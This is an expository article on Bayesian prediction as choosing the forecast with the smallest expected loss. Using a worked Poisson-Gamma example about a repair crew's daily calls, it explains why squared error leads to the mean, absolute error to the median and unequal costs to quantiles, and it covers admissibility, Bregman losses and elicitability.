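# Bayesian prediction as minimising expected loss: log loss, squared error, absolute error and linex

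## Forecasting as a choice under a loss function

In Bayesian prediction, a forecaster expresses uncertainty about a future outcome as probabilities and revises them as data come in. The result is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, such as the amounts of rain that could fall tomorrow. Many decisions need a single number instead, such as how many units of blood a hospital should order or how many megawatts a grid operator should commit. To choose that number, the forecaster needs a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome. The forecast with the smallest expected loss is the Bayes forecast, which textbooks call optimal.

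The Bayes forecast is optimal relative to a model of how the data arise, a prior (the probabilities the forecaster starts from) and a loss. Changing any of these may change the optimal forecast, and if one of them is badly wrong, the forecast may be poor.

The framework belongs to statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald introduced, building on the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, call it probably the most popular way of thinking about Bayesian prediction. Most of its theorems are about estimating an unknown parameter, and statisticians long assumed that they extend to predicting a future observation. Gopalan (2015), in *Admissibility of a posterior predictive decision rule*, wrote out the extension after finding that two standard textbooks describe it as easy but don't state a result.

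### A repair crew and its calls

Suppose a company wants to forecast how many calls its on-call repair crew will get tomorrow. The crew got 1, 0 and 3 calls on the last three days. These counts are the data, and tomorrow's count is the outcome.

The company assumes that daily calls follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the rate is θ calls a day, the probability of y calls on any one day is θ^y e^(−θ) / y!. The parameter θ is unknown.

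Before looking at the three counts, the company has some idea of what θ might be, and a prior distribution expresses it. Take a Gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1. A Gamma distribution spreads probability over the positive numbers, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate, so this prior expects 2 calls a day. Its density is θe^(−θ), which is fairly spread out: rates of half a call and of four calls a day are both quite believable. (The "rate" of a Gamma distribution is not a rate of calls. It acts more like a number of days of earlier experience.)

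The likelihood is the probability of the data for each possible value of θ. Multiplying the Poisson probabilities of 1, 0 and 3 calls gives θ⁴e^(−3θ) / 6. Bayes' formula multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities of θ after seeing the data. Here the product is proportional to θ⁵e^(−4θ), so the posterior is a Gamma distribution with shape 6 and rate 4. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives the general rule, which is to add the number of calls to the prior's shape and the number of days to its rate. The posterior mean is 6/4 = 1.5 calls a day, a weighted average of the prior mean of 2 and the observed average of 1.33, with a quarter of the weight on the prior mean.

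One step remains, because the company wants to know about tomorrow and not about θ. For each value of θ the model gives a Poisson distribution for tomorrow's count. Averaging these distributions, each weighted by its posterior probability, gives the predictive distribution. The average is an integral over θ:

p(y | data) = ∫ [θ^y e^(−θ) / y!] × [4⁶ θ⁵ e^(−4θ) / 5!] dθ

Collecting the powers of θ leaves a standard integral, whose value is (y + 5)! / 5^(y+6). So

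p(y | data) = [(y + 5)! / (5! y!)] × (4/5)⁶ × (1/5)^y

This is a negative binomial distribution. The probability of no calls is 0.8⁶, or 0.262. Multiplying the probability of y calls by (y + 6) / (5(y + 1)) gives the probability of y + 1 calls. When y = 0 the factor is 6/5, so the probability of one call is 0.315.

| Calls tomorrow | Predictive distribution | Poisson with θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.262 | 0.223 |
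| 1 | 0.315 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.220 | 0.251 |
| 3 | 0.117 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.047 |
| 5 or more | 0.033 | 0.019 |

The last column shows the plug-in forecast, which treats one estimate of θ as if it were the true value. The predictive distribution has the same mean, 1.5, but puts more probability on quiet days and on very busy ones. Its variance is 1.875, against 1.5 for the plug-in. The extra 0.375 is the posterior variance of θ, which the plug-in ignores. *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison* (Vehtari and Ojanen, 2012) treats the plug-in as an approximation that a forecaster can defend informally when the ignored uncertainty hardly affects the predictions, which is not the case here with three days of data.

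### Forecasts, losses and posterior expected loss

A forecast can be a single number, such as "two calls", or a probability distribution. Either way, the loss function L(a, y) gives the penalty for issuing forecast a when the outcome is y. For a single-number forecast, the error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means the forecast was too high.

It is easy to summarise a distribution without stating a loss, but then there is no basis for choosing one summary over another. Clarke and Yao recount Francis Galton's 1907 study of a competition in which about 800 men paid to guess the dressed weight of an ox. Galton argued for the median of the 787 usable guesses as the crowd's verdict, but a later analysis showed that the mean was closer. One ox cannot settle which summary is right, because that depends on the loss assigned to an error of each size. The competition left that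 loss unspecified, except that only the closest guess won the prize.

Ideally the loss comes from the application. Vehtari and Ojanen cite medical work that measures loss in years of life adjusted for health, and a health-policy study that counted both the cost of collecting data and the accuracy of the predictions. But Sosa and colleagues observe that experts often struggle to quantify their preferences or to defend one loss over another, so most analysts fall back on a few standard functions.

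Given a loss, the posterior expected loss of a forecast a is its average loss under the predictive distribution, for the data x that the forecaster has actually seen:

ρ(a | x) = Σ L(a, y) p(y | x), summing over the possible outcomes y

The Bayes forecast is the a that minimises the posterior expected loss. Suppose the repair crew's loss is 1 for any wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. The posterior expected loss is then the probability of being wrong, which is 0.738 for a forecast of no calls, 0.685 for one call and 0.780 for two, so the Bayes forecast is one call. A company that pays more for a missed customer than for an idle engineer would have a different loss and, with the same table of probabilities, probably a different Bayes forecast.

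The formula includes a loss but no explicit model or prior, since both are inside p(y | x), as Clarke and Yao note. They add that the forecaster should believe the model, but that such models are seldom available or convincing in practice. The calculation can be done without one, and it doesn't test whether calls are Poisson or whether the crew's Mondays differ from its Saturdays, so 0.685 is the true chance of error only if the model and prior are sound.

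### Who averages over what

Posterior expected loss treats the observed data as fixed. Before the three days began, the company could instead have asked how good a given rule is for turning any three counts into a forecast. A rule d is a function, and d(x) is its forecast after data x. For example, one rule forecasts the average of the three counts, and another forecasts the posterior mean, which under the company's prior is (2 + total calls) / 4.

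The risk of a rule is its average loss over possible data and outcomes, for one fixed value of the parameter:

R(θ, d) = Σ L(d(x), y) p(x | θ) p(y | θ), summing over data sets x and outcomes y

Risk is therefore a curve over the possible values of θ. Frequentist statisticians, who do not assign probabilities to parameters, judge rules by this curve. Under squared-error loss, the plain average has risk θ + θ/3. The first term is the variance of tomorrow's count, which no rule based on past counts can reduce, and the second is the variance of a three-day average. The posterior-mean rule has risk θ + (θ² − θ + 4) / 16. This is lower than the plain average's risk if the true rate is between about 0.71 and 5.62 calls a day, and higher outside that range. The company does not know θ, so comparing the curves does not tell it which rule to use.

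Bayes risk turns the curve into a number by averaging it over the prior:

r(d) = ∫ R(θ, d) p(θ) dθ

Bayes risk is also called integrated risk, as in *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010). Under the company's prior, θ has mean 2 and θ² has mean 6. The plain average has Bayes risk 2 + 2/3, about 2.67, and the posterior-mean rule has 2 + 8/16, or 2.5. The posterior-mean rule does better because the prior puts about 82% of its probability on the range where that rule's risk curve is lower. A company with a different prior could find that the plain average does better.

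| Quantity | What stays fixed | What varies in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior expected loss | the data and the forecast | the outcome, and the parameter behind it |
| Risk | the parameter and the rule | the data and the outcome |
| Bayes risk | the rule | the parameter, the data and the outcome |

### Minimising one data set at a time

The central result of the subject is that a forecaster who wants the rule with the smallest Bayes risk only needs to minimise posterior expected loss for the observed data. This avoids nearly all the work of searching over functions that give a forecast for every possible data set.

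The proof takes a few lines. Write the Bayes risk out in full, with all three averages showing:

r(d) = ∫ Σ L(d(x), y) p(y | θ) p(x | θ) p(θ) dθ, summing over x and y

Bayes' formula says that p(x | θ) p(θ) equals p(θ | x) p(x), where p(x) is the probability that model and prior together give to data set x before anyone has seen it. Make that substitution. Because losses are never negative, the order of summing and integrating does not matter (mathematicians know this as a case of Fubini's theorem), so the integral over θ can go first. It touches only p(y | θ) p(θ | x), and integrating that product over θ gives exactly the predictive distribution p(y | x). What is left is

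r(d) = Σ p(x) × [Σ L(d(x), y) p(y | x)] = Σ p(x) ρ(d(x) | x)

where the outer sum runs over data sets and the inner one over outcomes. So Bayes risk is posterior expected loss averaged over the possible data sets.

The weights p(x) are the same for every rule, and the forecast d(x) affects only the term for x in the sum. If the forecaster can choose each forecast without regard to other data sets, making each term as small as possible makes the whole sum as small as possible. Conversely, a rule that misses the minimum on some data set of positive probability has a larger Bayes risk than necessary. The argument would fail if the forecaster could not choose each forecast separately. If the company insisted on a fixed multiple of the three-day average, for example, a better forecast for one data set could mean a worse one for another.

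In the crew's example, the posterior-mean rule has a posterior expected squared error of 5(2 + s) / 16 after a total of s calls in three days. Under the prior, the expected total is 6 calls, and substituting s = 6 gives 2.5, which matches the Bayes risk found by the other route.

The minimisation is easier to follow in a problem small enough to list every rule. The University of Washington lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* contain one. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, and a player who sees only its colour must name the urn. Naming urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1 incurs a loss of 10, and the opposite mistake a loss of 6. There are eight deterministic rules, one for each set of colours on which the player names urn 1.

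| Says "urn 1" on | Risk if urn 1 | Risk if urn 2 | Bayes risk, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| no colour | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| green | 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| blue | 8 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| red | 9 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| red, blue | 7 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| red, green | 2 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| blue, green | 1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| every colour | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |

If each urn is equally likely beforehand, the smallest Bayes risk is 2.1, achieved by saying "urn 1" only after a green ball. The player can find this rule without tabulating all the rules, by choosing the answer with the smaller expected loss after each colour. After a green ball, the posterior probability of urn 1 is 7/9, so the expected loss is 6 × 2/9 = 1.33 for saying "urn 1" and 7.78 for saying "urn 2". The corresponding losses are 4 and 3.33 after a blue ball, and 4.8 and 2 after a red ball, so the player should say "urn 2" in both cases. Weighted by the probabilities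 of green, blue and red (0.45, 0.30 and 0.25), the three smallest losses again add up to 2.1.

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, describes this agreement as the dynamic consistency of Bayesian decision making: the plan that looks best before the data arrive is still the best thing to do afterwards. (Strictly, it holds for almost every data set, since a rule may do as it likes on data of probability zero.)

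The theorem in the *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* notes makes three assumptions, any of which can fail: the prior is a proper probability distribution, at least one rule has finite Bayes risk, and, for almost every data set, some forecast attains the minimum.

Statisticians who want to assume as little as possible about θ sometimes use a prior weight such as 1/θ, whose total over all positive numbers is infinite. With the crew's data this still gives a usable posterior, a Gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 3, whose mean is the plain average, 1.33. But Bayes risk is an average over the prior, and a weight with an infinite total is not a probability distribution. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) notes that with such a prior the Bayes risk is in general undefined, while the posterior expected loss may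 still make sense. A forecaster can still minimise the posterior expected loss, which gives a generalised Bayes rule, but the theorem no longer applies. If the crew had received no calls in the three days, the posterior would also have had infinite total weight.

A proper prior can still give an infinite Bayes risk. For example, the prior density 1/(1 + θ)² has total probability one but an infinite mean. Under squared error every rule has a risk of at least θ, so every rule has infinite Bayes risk. The posterior expected loss is still finite after any three days of data, and minimising it gives a definite forecast, but that forecast no longer has a lower Bayes risk than the others. A minimum may also not exist. If the company may forecast any number strictly greater than 2, forecasts closer to 2 are always better under squared error, so none is best.

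Uncertainty about the prior causes a deeper problem, because the preferred option can depend on whether the worst-case expected loss is calculated before or after seeing the data. Some statisticians work with a set of priors and choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Lim gives an example in which an official must approve or reject a policy after seeing a study that correctly indicates whether the policy is harmful or helpful with probability p > 1/2. Every prior in the official's set makes harmful and helpful policies equally likely, with average effects of −t and +t, where t can be anything from 1 to 3. Before the study, the worst-case expected loss from always approving is zero, because the harms and benefits cancel under every prior. After the study, the worst case is t = 3 if the result points to harm and t = 1 if it points to benefit. No single prior has both values,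 but the average expected loss in these worst cases is 2p − 1, which is above zero, so an official who uses this calculation prefers rejecting. With a single prior, the two calculations always agree.

### From a loss on the outcome to a loss on the parameter

The older theorems of decision theory have losses of the form "the estimate is a and the true parameter is θ". To use them, a forecaster can convert a loss on the outcome into a loss on the parameter by averaging over the outcome while θ stays fixed:

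ℓ(a, θ) = Σ L(a, y) p(y | θ), summing over y

Averaging ℓ(a, θ) over the posterior gives back the posterior expected loss ρ(a | x). Vehtari and Ojanen point out that the two formulations differ only in the order of integration. The conversion assumes that past and future counts are independent given θ; otherwise the converted loss also depends on the data.

For the crew under squared error, ℓ(a, θ) = θ + (a − θ)². The first term does not depend on the forecast a, so forecasting tomorrow's count reduces to estimating the rate θ. With a = 1.5, the posterior average of ℓ is 1.5 + 0.375 = 1.875, the predictive variance found earlier. Other losses change form when averaged over the count. The all-or-nothing loss becomes one minus the Poisson probability of a calls, which is a smooth function of θ, not an all-or-nothing loss on θ. A forecaster who used the most probable value of θ under that loss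 would forecast 1.25 calls, which is impossible.

Vehtari and Ojanen prefer to define the loss in terms of the outcome. The company can calculate the loss from its forecast tomorrow evening, when it knows the outcome, but it can never calculate ℓ(a, θ) because θ is never observed.

### Rules that another rule beats

Comparing risk curves did not decide between the plain average and the posterior mean, because each had lower risk for some parameter values. In other cases the comparison is enough. A rule that forecasts yesterday's count and ignores the other two days has risk 2θ under squared error. The plain average has risk 4θ/3, which is lower for every positive rate, so the company needs no prior to reject the first rule. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher for every parameter value and lower for at least one, and a rule is admissible if no rule dominates it. Among the urn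 rules, saying "urn 1" only on green dominates saying it only on red, only on blue, or on both red and blue. Saying it on blue and green dominates saying it on red and green.

A Bayes forecasting rule is admissible if it is essentially unique, meaning that every rule with the minimum Bayes risk has the same risk curve. Suppose another rule d′ dominated it, with risk no higher at any θ and lower at some θ. The Bayes risk of d′, which is its risk averaged over the prior, would be no higher than the minimum, so it would equal the minimum. By uniqueness, d′ would then have the same risk curve as the Bayes rule, which contradicts its being lower somewhere. The posterior-mean rule for the crew is essentially unique, and therefore admissible, because under squared error each data set has exactly one best forecast.

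Gopalan shows that a Bayes rule is admissible, even if it isn't unique, when the prior density is positive everywhere and risks vary continuously with the parameter. Suppose another rule had no higher risk at any value of θ and lower risk at one value. By continuity, its risk would also be lower in a neighbourhood of that value. The prior gives that neighbourhood positive weight, so the other rule would have a strictly lower Bayes risk, which is impossible because the Bayes rule minimises Bayes risk. With finitely many parameter values, positive prior weight on each is enough.

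Some such assumption is necessary. Suppose urn 1 has no red balls and the player is certain that the ball comes from urn 1. Saying "urn 1" on every colour is then a Bayes rule, with an expected loss of zero. Saying "urn 2" on red and "urn 1" on every other colour is also a Bayes rule, because the prior gives zero probability to urn 2, the only case in which the two rules differ. But the second rule dominates the first, since its loss is the same if the ball comes from urn 1 and lower by 6 whenever a red ball comes from urn 2.

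Admissibility is also a weak requirement. A rule that forecasts two calls every day, whatever the data, is admissible. If the true rate is exactly 2, no rule has lower risk under squared error, and any rule that matches it there must also forecast 2 after every possible data set, so no rule dominates it. It is also a Bayes rule for a company that was certain from the start that the rate was 2. Admissibility rules out losses the forecaster could have avoided whatever the truth, but it does not rule out a foolish prior. Complete-class theorems address the larger question of whether every rule worth considering is a Bayes rule or close to one. Why a forecaster should have a prior in the first place is a separate question, and the usual arguments for having one start from axioms of rational choice.

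## The best single number under squared error and absolute error

Given a predictive distribution and a loss, a forecaster finds the Bayes forecast by minimising the expected loss, a function of one variable. Most applications use a loss that is linear or quadratic in the error, as *Bayesian point estimation and prediction* (1974) noted, although many practical situations call for something else. Under squared error, (a − y)², the loss from an error of two calls is four times the loss from an error of one. Under absolute error, |a − y|, it is twice as large. For the repair crew, the best forecast is 1.5 calls under squared error and 1 call under absolute error.

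### Squared error and the mean

Let Y be tomorrow's count, which the company does not know yet, and let E stand for an average under the predictive distribution. Call the mean of that distribution m. Adding and subtracting m inside the square gives

(a − Y)² = (a − m)² + 2(a − m)(m − Y) + (m − Y)²

Now average both sides. The term (a − m)² is a fixed number. The product term averages to zero, because m − Y does, and (m − Y)² averages to the variance of the predictive distribution. So

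E(a − Y)² = Var(Y) + (a − m)²

The forecast has no effect on the variance, and the squared distance from the mean is zero when a = m. The Bayes forecast under squared error is therefore the predictive mean, and any other forecast increases the expected loss by the square of its distance from the mean.

The crew's predictive distribution has mean 1.5 and variance 1.875, so the expected squared error is 1.875 at a forecast of 1.5 calls and 1.875 + 0.5² = 2.125 at a forecast of 1 or 2. Those two forecasts tie if the company must name a whole number. A forecast of 1.5 can never be exactly right, but squared error includes no extra reward for an exact match.

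The same identity splits the variance. For a fixed θ, the outcome has mean E(Y | θ), and putting m in place of a gives an average squared distance from m of Var(Y | θ) + (m − E(Y | θ))². Averaging this over the posterior gives

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

The term E[Var(Y | θ)] is outcome noise, the variation that would remain if the company knew θ exactly. The term Var(E[Y | θ]) comes from not knowing θ. For the crew, these terms equal the posterior mean and variance of θ, found above to be 1.5 and 0.375.

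More data reduce only the parameter uncertainty. If the crew had recorded 40 calls over 30 days, the noise would be 1.355 and the parameter uncertainty 0.044. Sosa and colleagues show the same pattern in a normal model whose observations have variance 1. The predictive variance there is 1 plus the posterior variance of the unknown mean, so it falls towards 1 as observations accumulate.

Plugging in θ = 1.5 gives the same forecast but an expected squared error of 1.5, which is too low by the posterior variance of θ. If the company plugged in the most probable rate, 1.25, it would forecast 1.25 calls, with an expected squared error of 1.9375.

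### Absolute error and the median

Suppose the company raises its forecast from a by a tiny amount δ. If the count turns out to be a or lower, the absolute error grows by δ. If the count is higher than a, the error shrinks by δ. The expected loss therefore changes by

δ × [P(Y ≤ a) − P(Y > a)]

Under absolute error, raising the forecast reduces the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies above it. The best forecast is a median, a number with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it.

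For the crew, the Bayes forecast under absolute error is the median, 1. A forecast of 0 has an expected absolute error of 1.5, the mean count. The probability of zero calls is only 0.262, so raising the forecast from 0 to 1 lowers the expected loss by 0.738 − 0.262 = 0.476, to 1.024. The probability of at most one call is 0.577, so the loss rises beyond 1, at first by about 0.15 per call, and reaches 1.101 at a forecast of 1.5.

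The derivation uses only how much probability lies on each side of the forecast, not how far away it lies. If the 3.3% chance of five or more calls were instead a 3.3% chance of exactly fifty, the mean would rise from 1.5 to 2.96, but the median would still be 1.

Some distributions have more than one median. If 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls each had probability 1/4, half of the probability would lie at or below 1 and half at or above 2, so every number from 1 to 2 would be a median. Each of these forecasts would give the minimum expected absolute error, which is 1. Squared error has only one best forecast when the variance is finite and the forecast can be any number, because (a − m)² has a single lowest point.

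A median exists even when the mean is infinite. With the infinite-mean prior 1/(1 + θ)² from the previous section and no data yet, the probability of no calls is 0.404 and the probability of one call is 0.193, so the median is 1. The expected absolute error is infinite for every forecast here, so it cannot rank them. The standard remedy is to subtract |y| from the loss, which Gneiting (2009) mentions for medians in several dimensions in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. The difference |a − y| − |y| lies between −|a| and |a|, so its average is finite. Since |y| does not depend on the forecast, subtracting it does not change which forecast is best.

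Sosa and colleagues also point out that applying an increasing transformation to a quantity transforms its median in the same way, but generally not its mean. Suppose the crew's overtime bill is the square of the number of calls. The median bill is 1, the square of the median count. The mean bill is the variance of the count plus the square of its mean, 1.875 + 1.5² = 4.125, whereas the square of the mean count is only 2.25. A company that wants to forecast its bill under squared error therefore has to average the bill itself.

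Absolute error is unsuitable when the forecast is a probability. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability 0.7 and reports the number r, and the loss is the distance of r from 1 if the event happens and from 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss is

0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r

If a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7, the expected absolute error of reporting r is 0.7 − 0.4r. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.42, but reporting 1 gives the minimum, 0.30, because the median of a yes-or-no outcome is 0 or 1 unless the chances are exactly even. Under squared error the expected loss is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², which is smallest at the honest report of 0.7, because the mean of an outcome coded as 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1. Squared error is therefore a proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events, unlike absolute error.

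### Laplace and Gauss

Pierre-Simon Laplace published the result about the median in a 1774 memoir. *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) describes it as the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, the reasoning from observed effects to the probabilities of their causes. Laplace asked which single value to take from three differing observations of the same quantity, such as the time of an astronomical event. *Laplace’s “Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens.” (1774)* (Gill, 2021) sets out the two conditions he considered. The first was that the true time should be equally likely to fall before or after the chosen value, and the second was that the sum of the possible errors, each multiplied by its probability, should be as small as possible. Laplace proved that the same value, the median, satisfies both.

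Laplace returned to the question in *Mémoire sur les probabilités*, printed in 1781. He conceded that a mean can be defined in infinitely many ways, but argued that the choice is not arbitrary. In games of chance, people value a prospect by multiplying each gain by its probability and adding the results, and he argued that errors should be treated the same way. His proof shifts the chosen value by a tiny amount and compares the areas on each side, as in the derivation above. The method also gave the arithmetic mean of the observations, but only under assumptions such as errors without any limit, which Laplace considered "beyond all likelihood".

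Carl Friedrich Gauss used squared error instead. In 1809 he had justified least squares by maximum likelihood, which selects the value that makes the observations most probable. In 1823 he gave a new justification, which he thought preferable, based on an average measure of loss and specifically on minimum variance, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gauss, Carl Friedrich*. Gauss averaged over the possible measurement errors for a fixed true value, which gives a risk, whereas Laplace averaged over the possible true values for fixed observations, which gives a posterior expected loss.

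### Unequal costs and quantiles

A forecast that is one call too low rarely costs the same as a forecast that is one call too high. The lecture notes in Lancaster University's *Week 5 Bayesian statistics* define a loss with a cost of K₁ for each unit by which the forecast is too low and K₂ for each unit by which it is too high. Raising the forecast by δ now changes the expected loss by

δ × [K₂ P(Y ≤ a) − K₁ P(Y > a)]

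The change in expected loss is zero when P(Y ≤ a) = α, where α = K₁ / (K₁ + K₂). The best forecast is therefore the α-quantile, the number with probability α at or below it. For counts, the cumulative probability rises in jumps, so the best forecast is the smallest number at which that probability reaches α. When K₁ = K₂, α is 1/2 and the best forecast is again the median.

If a missed call costs the company three times as much as an idle engineer, α is 0.75. The probability of at most one call is 0.577 and the probability of at most two is 0.797, so the best forecast is two calls.

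| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected cost, low errors 3 and high errors 1 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.125 | 1.500 | 4.500 |
| 1 | 2.125 | 1.024 | 2.549 |
| 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.101 | 2.202 |
| 2 | 2.125 | 1.178 | 1.855 |
| 3 | 4.125 | 1.772 | 2.043 |

Gneiting traces the result to textbooks by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Ferguson (1967). It is also the basis of quantile regression, which estimates how a quantile depends on other variables. In finance, a quantile of a distribution of losses is often called value-at-risk.

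When squared errors are weighted unequally, the best forecast is called an expectile. At the mean, the average shortfall and the average excess are equal (for the crew, both are 0.55 calls). If squared errors count three times as much when the forecast is too low, the best forecast is the point where three times the average shortfall equals the average excess, which for the crew is 2.13 calls.

*On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) describes a decision for which a quantile is the right forecast. Someone takes a precaution only if the forecast exceeds a threshold t. The penalty is α for a miss, where the outcome exceeds t but the forecast does not, and 1 − α for a false alarm. The expected penalty is (1 − α) P(Y ≤ t) with the precaution and α P(Y > t) without it, so the precaution is worthwhile when P(Y ≤ t) is below α. This happens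 exactly when the α-quantile is above t, so acting on the α-quantile gives the best decision at every threshold. Adding up the penalties over all thresholds between the forecast and the outcome gives the unequal linear loss, scaled so that K₁ = α and K₂ = 1 − α.

### Which losses make the mean optimal

Squared error is not the only loss that leads to the mean. Take any convex function φ, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, and define

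L(a, y) = φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a)

This is the height of the graph at y above the tangent line drawn at a. It is never negative, because a convex graph never dips below its tangents. Losses of this form are Bregman losses, and φ(y) = y² gives squared error. Averaging over the predictive distribution and subtracting the value at a = m leaves

E L(a, Y) − E L(m, Y) = φ(m) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(m − a)

The right-hand side is L(a, m), which is never negative, so no forecast beats the mean.

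Leonard Savage proved the converse in 1971: under mild smoothness conditions, a loss that is zero for a perfect forecast and makes the mean optimal for every distribution must be a Bregman loss. Gneiting explains the proof through a general method due to Kent Osband. Suppose the outcome is u with probability p and v otherwise, so that the mean is m = pu + (1 − p)v. Write L′ for the rate at which the loss changes with the forecast. If m is the best forecast, the expected loss must be flat there:

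p L′(m, u) + (1 − p) L′(m, v) = 0

The definition of the mean gives a matching equation, p(m − u) + (1 − p)(m − v) = 0. Together, the two equations imply that L′(m, u) / (m − u) equals L′(m, v) / (m − v). Since u and v can be any two outcomes on opposite sides of m, this ratio depends only on the forecast, and we can write L′(a, y) = h(a)(a − y) for some function h. Integrating from a = y, where the loss is zero, gives the Bregman formula, with h as the second derivative of φ. The function h cannot be negative, because some forecasts would then have a negative loss, so φ is convex.

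The words "for every distribution" are essential. Gneiting cites a 1969 theorem by Clive Granger about symmetric distributions with a single peak. Their mean, median and most probable value coincide, and that common value is optimal under any loss that depends only on the error, treats high and low errors alike and is smallest at zero. The choice between squared and absolute error therefore matters little to a forecaster with a bell-shaped predictive distribution. It does matter to the crew's forecaster, because the crew's distribution is skewed.

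Savage also showed that squared error, up to a constant multiple, is the only Bregman loss that depends only on the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If L′(a, y) = h(a)(a − y) depends only on a − y, then h must be constant, so φ is quadratic.

Other Bregman losses can look quite unlike squared error. Setting φ(y) = −log y, for positive quantities, gives

L(a, y) = y/a − log(y/a) − 1

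Econometricians call this loss QLIKE, and *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) notes its regular use for forecasts of the variance of financial returns. It depends on the ratio of outcome to forecast. If the outcome is 4, the loss is 0.307 for a forecast of 2 and 0.193 for a forecast of 8. The mean is still the best forecast under this loss, so treating high and low errors unequally does not by itself rule out the mean.

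Two Bregman losses agree about the best forecast but can rank the others differently. For the crew, φ(y) = y log y works but QLIKE does not, because a day may bring no calls. This φ gives the loss y log(y/a) − y + a. The expected loss is 0.108 higher for a forecast of 1 than for a forecast of 1.5, but only 0.068 higher for a forecast of 2. A company that must name a whole number would therefore choose 2 under this loss, whereas 1 and 2 tie under squared error. The choice of Bregman loss also matters when comparing two imperfect forecasters.

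### Which losses make a quantile optimal

The matching result for quantiles, which Gneiting credits to Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000), replaces the convex function with a non-decreasing function g. Under similar conditions, a loss makes the α-quantile optimal for every distribution exactly when it has the form

L(a, y) = (1{a ≥ y} − α)(g(a) − g(y))

Here 1{a ≥ y} is 1 if the forecast is at least as high as the outcome and 0 otherwise. A forecast that is too low has loss α(g(y) − g(a)), and one that is too high has loss (1 − α)(g(a) − g(y)). With g(y) = y this is the unequal linear loss. Gneiting calls the family generalised piecewise linear.

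When g is strictly increasing, each of these losses is the unequal linear loss applied to g(Y). The α-quantile of g(Y) is g of the α-quantile of Y, so the α-quantile of Y minimises the expected loss. In terms of thresholds, g gives some decisions more weight than others, but the α-quantile is right for each decision whatever the weights.

With α = 1/2 and g(y) = log y, again for positive quantities, the loss is half the absolute value of log(a/y). When the outcome is 4, forecasts of 2 and 8 therefore have the same loss. Like QLIKE, this loss depends on the ratio of forecast to outcome, but the best forecast is the median.

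### Telling the forecaster what to report

A loss is consistent for a feature of a distribution, such as the mean, if reporting that feature minimises the expected loss for every distribution. It is strictly consistent if no other report does as well. For example, Bregman losses are consistent for the mean, and strictly consistent when φ is strictly convex and the expectations are finite. Gneiting notes that a loss is consistent for a feature exactly when that feature is always a Bayes forecast under the loss. A consistent loss gives forecasters an incentive to report the requested feature of the distribution they believe, as *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) explains.

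A feature of a distribution is elicitable if some loss is strictly consistent for it, meaning that only the feature's true value minimises expected loss. Means, quantiles and expectiles are elicitable, but the variance is not. If two distributions share the value of an elicitable feature, any mixture of them shares it too. This is because the expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under the two distributions, so a report that minimises both also minimises the average. The variance doesn't have this property, since an outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 1 both have variance 0, but an even mixture of the two has variance 0.25.

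Variance forecasts in finance can still be scored. If the mean return is known to be zero, the variance is the mean of the squared return, so Bregman losses such as QLIKE apply. A forecaster can also report the mean and the mean square together, which determine the variance. Gneiting proved that conditional value-at-risk, a popular risk measure that averages the losses beyond a chosen quantile, is not elicitable either. No loss function for that single number gives an honest report the lowest expected loss under every distribution.

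Suppose three employees of the repair company share the predictive distribution in the first table, and their manager asks each of them for a "best forecast". They could answer 1, 1.5 and 2 simply because they interpret "best" differently. If the manager then scores them by absolute error, the employee who reported the mean will probably score worse over time than the one who reported the median. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who in 2009 criticised surveys that ask for a prediction without defining "best". In a contest Gneiting simulated, a forecaster who knew the true process and reported its mean did worse under absolute error than a naive rival.

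Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast must, in advance, either disclose the loss or name an elicitable feature, which must then be scored with a loss that is consistent for it. Using several losses is fine if all of them are consistent for the same feature. Otherwise, forecasters should be free to submit a different number for each loss. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates for 2010 by five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error, and Gneiting called it impossible to minimise both.

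Under absolute percentage error, |a − y| / y, the best forecast can be far below both the mean and the median. Dividing by y has the same effect on the best forecast as multiplying each outcome's probability by 1/y and rescaling, so the best forecast is the median of a distribution that gives more weight to small outcomes. If sales of 10, 20 and 30 units are equally likely, the new weights are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 2, and more than half of the total falls on 10. The best forecast is therefore 10, with an expected error of 39%. A forecast of 20, the mean and median of sales, has an expected error of 44%.

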